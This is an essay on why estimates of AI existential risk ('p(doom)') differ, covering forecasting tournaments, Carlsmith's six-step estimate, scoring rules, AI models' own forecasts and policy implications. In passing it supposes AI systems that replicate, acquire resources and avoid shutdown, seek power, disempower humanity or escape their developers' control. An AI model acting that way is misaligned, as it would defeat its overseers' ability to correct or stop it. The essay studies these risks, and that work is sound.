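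Rosenberg and colleagues also found differences in outlook that went beyond AI. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. They thought many things would have to go wrong for everyone to die. Concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that the arrival of humans had driven many less intelligent species to extinction. They thought many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would continue to live safely alongside machines smarter than them.

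### The search for evidence that would settle it

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their views on the larger one. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can plan its own replication, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. For a typical pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between their estimates, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

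Most of that would come from the concerned participants, who would worry less if METR found nothing. The median sceptic said a positive finding would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, but gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

A low prior makes it hard to find a question whose answer would have a larger expected effect on the forecast. A coherent person's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they are to hold each one. A sceptic at 0.1% can therefore give themselves at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. So the small expected changes in the sceptics' forecasts are not a sign of stubbornness.

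METR's question appears to remain open. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) discusses an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But an incident is not enough to settle the question, because settling it requires an evaluator to conclude that AI has all three abilities.

More capable AI would not necessarily bring the two sides together. Another question was whether AI would solve at least one of several famous mathematical problems, such as the Collatz conjecture, by 2030. The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%. If it happened, their estimates of existential catastrophe would be 20% and 0.12% respectively, which again leaves their odds about 200 times apart. A remarkable advance in AI can be weak evidence about doom if both sides already expect AI to become very powerful,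 as they did in this study. Each group gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in most economically important kinds of thinking by 2100.

### What the lack of agreement says about priors

The results are what one would expect if priors largely determined the estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues say that the groups "started with different priors" and then received little new evidence from their discussions. The merging theorem requires an endless stream of observations, so the groups' continued disagreement after eight weeks of argument does not contradict it. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which hints that their estimates partly reflected a general view of how dangerous the world is.

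But disagreement about likelihoods would produce the same lack of agreement. The organizers asked what participants would conclude if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten said it would raise their probability of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would mean people had learned to control powerful AI, while others thought it would mean dangerous AI was close.

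Participants were not always sure of their own likelihoods either. The median concerned participant put existential catastrophe at 37% after spending about ten minutes on what two increasingly destructive AI disasters would imply, but at 17% after spending about an hour on almost the same question. Evidence can't easily wash out a prior if people's views of what the evidence means can change this much with a little more thought.

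Social influence may also play a part. For each group, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano, halved their own estimates, the median concerned participant would drop to 6% and the median sceptic would not move. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would be more likely to treat a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of important new information than to simply defer to them. The study could not separate these explanations, and its 22 participants were too few to show how common either is.

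A record of accuracy might settle whose starting point is better if argument does not. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Someone treating the two groups' forecasts as rival hypotheses should multiply the odds in favour of the experts by about 3.7 after that result. But the result is evidence about who better understood the pace of AI progress, and it bears on the groups' extinction forecasts only as far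 as extinction depends on that pace.

Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and bioweapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The more accurate short-range forecasters were neither more nor less worried about long-run risk than the less accurate ones. These results give no reason to prefer the sceptics' priors on the grounds that many sceptics are superforecasters, or the experts' priors on the grounds that the experts were less surprised by AI. The test was also small and covered about three years. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

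## Whether p(doom) estimates mostly restate priors

If neither argument nor track records can bring forecasters together, a published p(doom) may mostly reflect what its owner believed at the start. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suspect that it does, and conclude that governments should not act on such numbers. The two computer scientists accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, and they don't mind p(doom) in academic work or private decisions. They object to its use in justifying laws, such as limits on releasing AI models for anyone to download. Their argument has four premises:

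1. No reference class or tested theory fixes the probability that AI will cause human extinction.
2. Where evidence leaves a probability open, forecasters fill the gap with judgement, which depends heavily on their priors.
3. Track records cannot show whose judgement to trust about an event this rare and unfamiliar.
4. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that does not rest on controversial beliefs they could reasonably reject.

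### Whether anything fixes the number

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers. Deciding who counts as similar takes judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For AI, forecasters have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people for comparison. We can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

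A good theory can support a probability estimate when there are no past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts. They can model how impacts become rarer as asteroids get larger, and estimate how large an asteroid must be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the resulting probability because it concerns a purely physical system. The future of AI also depends on inventions and governments, for which nobody has a comparable model.

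Forecasters can reply by breaking the question into steps that are easier to judge. The best-known attempt is Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which he drafted in 2021 and published in 2022. He gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% |
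| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do great damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%, and reviewers who used the same framework reached different probabilities, according to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*

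The steps help people see where they disagree. Someone might accept every number in the table except Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty of building safe AI, and the two could then focus on that. But each step needs its own prior, and differences between forecasters compound. A forecaster who gives all six steps 80% gets 26%, while one who gives them all 50% gets 1.6%. The choice of steps also matters, because these six describe one route to catastrophe and leave out others, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus.

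Forecasters can also make their estimates conditional. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts estimated the chance that, by 2050, AI will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 1% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 5% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

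Conditional forecasts let two people who disagree about the pace of AI progress find out whether they disagree about anything else. By 2030 they will also know whether progress has been closer to the slow or the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the panel's median without any condition as 2%. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, someone who put the risk at 5% under rapid progress, 1% under slow progress and 2% overall would have to give rapid progress a 25% chance. Evidence about AI progress will replace the 25%, but the 5% will still rest on judgement.

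### Other reasons why estimates differ

Even if no evidence determines p(doom), priors may not be the main reason people's estimates differ. Some of the difference is because people are estimating the chances of different events. The median expert on the same panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. That is about 30 times the panel's figure for the death of a tenth of humanity, yet a headline about the risk of "AI disaster" could accurately report either. The median superforecaster gave the smaller event a 70% chance, higher than the experts did.

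Wording can change estimates even when the event hardly changes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked AI researchers one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% when the question named "future AI advances" as the cause, and 10% when it named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so the narrower event got the higher probability. Different people answered each version, so the inconsistency is between groups rather than within any individual's answers.

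Still, wording accounts for only a small part of the spread. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers to the "AI advances" version ran from 0% to 70%, even though these researchers had all read the same wording. The question gave no date, so they may have had different ones in mind, but a version that asked about the next 100 years produced almost as wide a spread.

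Experts may disagree because some know less about the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning. Only 21% knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation. Those who knew more about it were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

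Field also gave participants a short passage to read, either a warning about technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and found no significant change in their opinions. A live event in March 2026 had more effect. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after the event, which began with a 13-minute talk at Harvard by Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A conversation with counterarguments and audience questions followed. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

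That jump looks larger than it was, because people chose from a few broad ranges. The mean rose by only six points, and 61% of the audience did not change their answer. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. Bayesian updating would produce roughly this pattern if the newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time and the experts had already taken them into account. But social pressure could also produce it, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title.

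What people have read or heard affects their estimates, at least early on. Among people who know the arguments well, the remaining disagreement is mostly about what will happen and what would cause it. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to identify the premises behind opinions about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. Guests who disagreed about existential risk seldom disagreed about present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, agree about the current state of the technology but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from failures.

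These findings support Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion if "prior" includes a person's views about what the evidence implies. They don't show that people begin with a fixed probability of doom and repeat it whatever they learn. They also give little insight into the differences between the figures celebrities give in the press, many of which are about different events.

### Estimates from AI models

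AI models now make these forecasts too. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard of forecasts from four leading models, which search the web and submit probabilities every week. At launch, their median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. The 2050 estimates ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra), a difference in odds of about a factor of five, even though all four models answered the same question and could search the same web.

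Kauk put the undated "AI advances" question from the researchers' survey to 241 models without web access. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. This agreement is not equivalent to a consensus among 241 experts. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect the models' training data, including published surveys of experts. Letting the models reason for longer hardly changed their best estimates. If models learn from much the same text, their agreement adds little to the opinions already in it.

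### Why track records are hard to use

Narayanan and Kapoor support their claim about track records with an example in which two forecasters, here called Fay and Gus, answer a long series of yes-or-no questions. The true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Fay always gives the true probability. Gus does too, except that he never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take to be 95% sure that Fay gets the better score.

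Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Fay and Gus differ only on the one question in a hundred where the true probability is below 1%, and Fay's expected advantage on those questions is about 0.0025 points. Averaged over all questions, her lead is 0.000025 points per question. Luck changes the score on a single question by a few tenths of a point, which is more than 10,000 times her lead. Averaging over N questions divides the effect of luck by the square root of N, so it takes more than 10,000², or a hundred million, questions for luck to shrink to the size of Fay's lead. With the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, it takes about a trillion.

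The number is so large partly because Fay and Gus answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both scores in much the same way, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. Scoring can therefore identify someone who exaggerates rare risks, if there are many rare events to score. But if Gus exaggerated the risk of floods and bank failures, we would still have to decide whether that is evidence about his p(doom), so the lack of a reference class is as much a problem for judging forecasters as it is for forecasting.

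Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring encourages high estimates. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of zero gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score if it happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to lean towards the top of their range. If they are torn equally between one in a million and 2%, their best answer is about 1%. This is less of a distortion than it sounds, because someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the risk is 2% should, by the ordinary rules of probability, put it at 1% or more.

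Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Tournaments can avoid the wait by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers, as the 2022 persuasion tournament did. This has worked for forecasts about Covid-19 policies. For AI risk, Narayanan and Kapoor fear that the medians from that tournament now give everyone an obvious number to copy.

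Harford sees more promise in smaller disasters, because people can observe them and might learn something about larger ones. AIRO includes forecasts of such harms. On the institute's human panel, both groups thought that if AI ever causes an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, it has a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. By scoring these forecasts, we should learn more within a few years about who is good at predicting harm from AI.

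Extrapolating from smaller accidents to extinction requires another assumption. Suppose AI accidents that kill at least 80 people happen once a year. The death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, is seven tenfold steps larger. If each step makes an accident three times rarer, we should expect one that large about every 2,000 years. If each step makes it ten times rarer, we should expect one every ten million years. Physics and a long record constrain how quickly the frequency of asteroid impacts falls with size, but a forecaster would have to take the rate for AI accidents from a prior. An AI takeover also might not follow the pattern of smaller accidents at all.

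### From a probability to a policy

The case against high estimates also applies to low ones. Someone who says the risk is negligible has no better reference class than someone who says it is 20%. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asks how the two can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk if nobody can estimate that risk reliably.

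They answer that high estimates carry a greater burden of evidence because campaigners use them to argue for laws that limit what people may do. Low estimates would need the same scrutiny if people used them to argue for restrictive laws. This is a reasonable principle about who has to persuade whom, but it is not evidence that the risk is low. It also treats leaving companies alone as the default, although the people whom a catastrophe would kill have not agreed to the risk. The claim that restrictions would make things worse needs its own evidence.

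As a second reader points out, a p(doom) is also a poor guide to policy because policymakers need to know how much a measure would change the risk, which a single probability doesn't show. Someone may have a low p(doom) because they expect governments to regulate AI strictly, so it would be odd to cite their number as a reason not to regulate. Similarly, astronomers who were certain that we would deflect any dangerous asteroid could put the risk at almost zero, but that would not be a reason to cancel the deflection programme.

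People can use the same p(doom) estimate to argue for opposite policies. Wright complains that company leaders quote a probability of catastrophe to justify building the technology themselves, arguing that superintelligence is coming anyway and only they can prevent the worst outcomes. Others quote similar figures to argue for stopping. People also disagree about what counts as a high estimate. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that about a thousand times too high for the label.

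Harford doubts that exchanging p(doom) figures is a good way to start a conversation about regulation. He tells a story about planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't consider whether mainframes or laptops and game consoles would meet it. Even a perfectly accurate forecast would not have helped them decide what to make. Likewise, we can't tell from a p(doom) of 10% whether to worry about engineered viruses, a race between armies or an AI that escapes its developers' control.

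### How to report an estimate that depends on a prior

Forecasters can make their estimates more useful without solving the problem of the priors. They can start by stating the event and the date, as Hubinger did, and any conditions.

They can also report the strength of their evidence separately from their prior. Imagine a forecaster who thinks that everything learned about AI so far is about ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming by 2100 as if it is not, but who could accept a likelihood ratio anywhere from 3 to 30. Instead of publishing one number, the forecaster could publish this table:

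| Prior | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| 1% | 3% | 9% | 23% |
| 10% | 25% | 53% | 77% |

Readers could then find the row closest to their own starting point and see how far the forecaster's evidence should move them. They could also reject the likelihood ratio, which is easier to argue about when it is stated separately from the prior. The method is limited because few people can say what they would have believed about AI before learning anything about it, and two forecasters might divide the same knowledge differently between prior and evidence. But even a rough table would show how much of a 9% estimate came from a 1% prior.

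The next step is to look for choices that make sense across the whole range of estimates. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people and a government values each life at $1 million, which is low by the standards of rich countries. A programme of safety tests costs $1 billion and would cut the risk by a hundredth of its current level. The programme is worth $80 billion to the sceptic, whose p(doom) is 0.1%, and $16 trillion to the pessimist, whose p(doom) is 20%, so both can support it without settling their disagreement. A pause in AI development that cost $10 trillion and halved the risk would be worth $4 trillion to the sceptic and $800 trillion to the pessimist, so only the pessimist should want it.

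The assumed effects of both measures are guesses too, and with stakes this large even a tiny probability can seem to justify almost anything. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell is reason enough to believe in God. They therefore set a stricter standard, that a policy should do more good than harm even if the risk from AI is negligible. The safety tests would meet it only if they had other benefits worth $1 billion, such as finding faults that criminals could exploit. The reader who objected to their confidence would also require a policy to do more good than harm if the risk is high.
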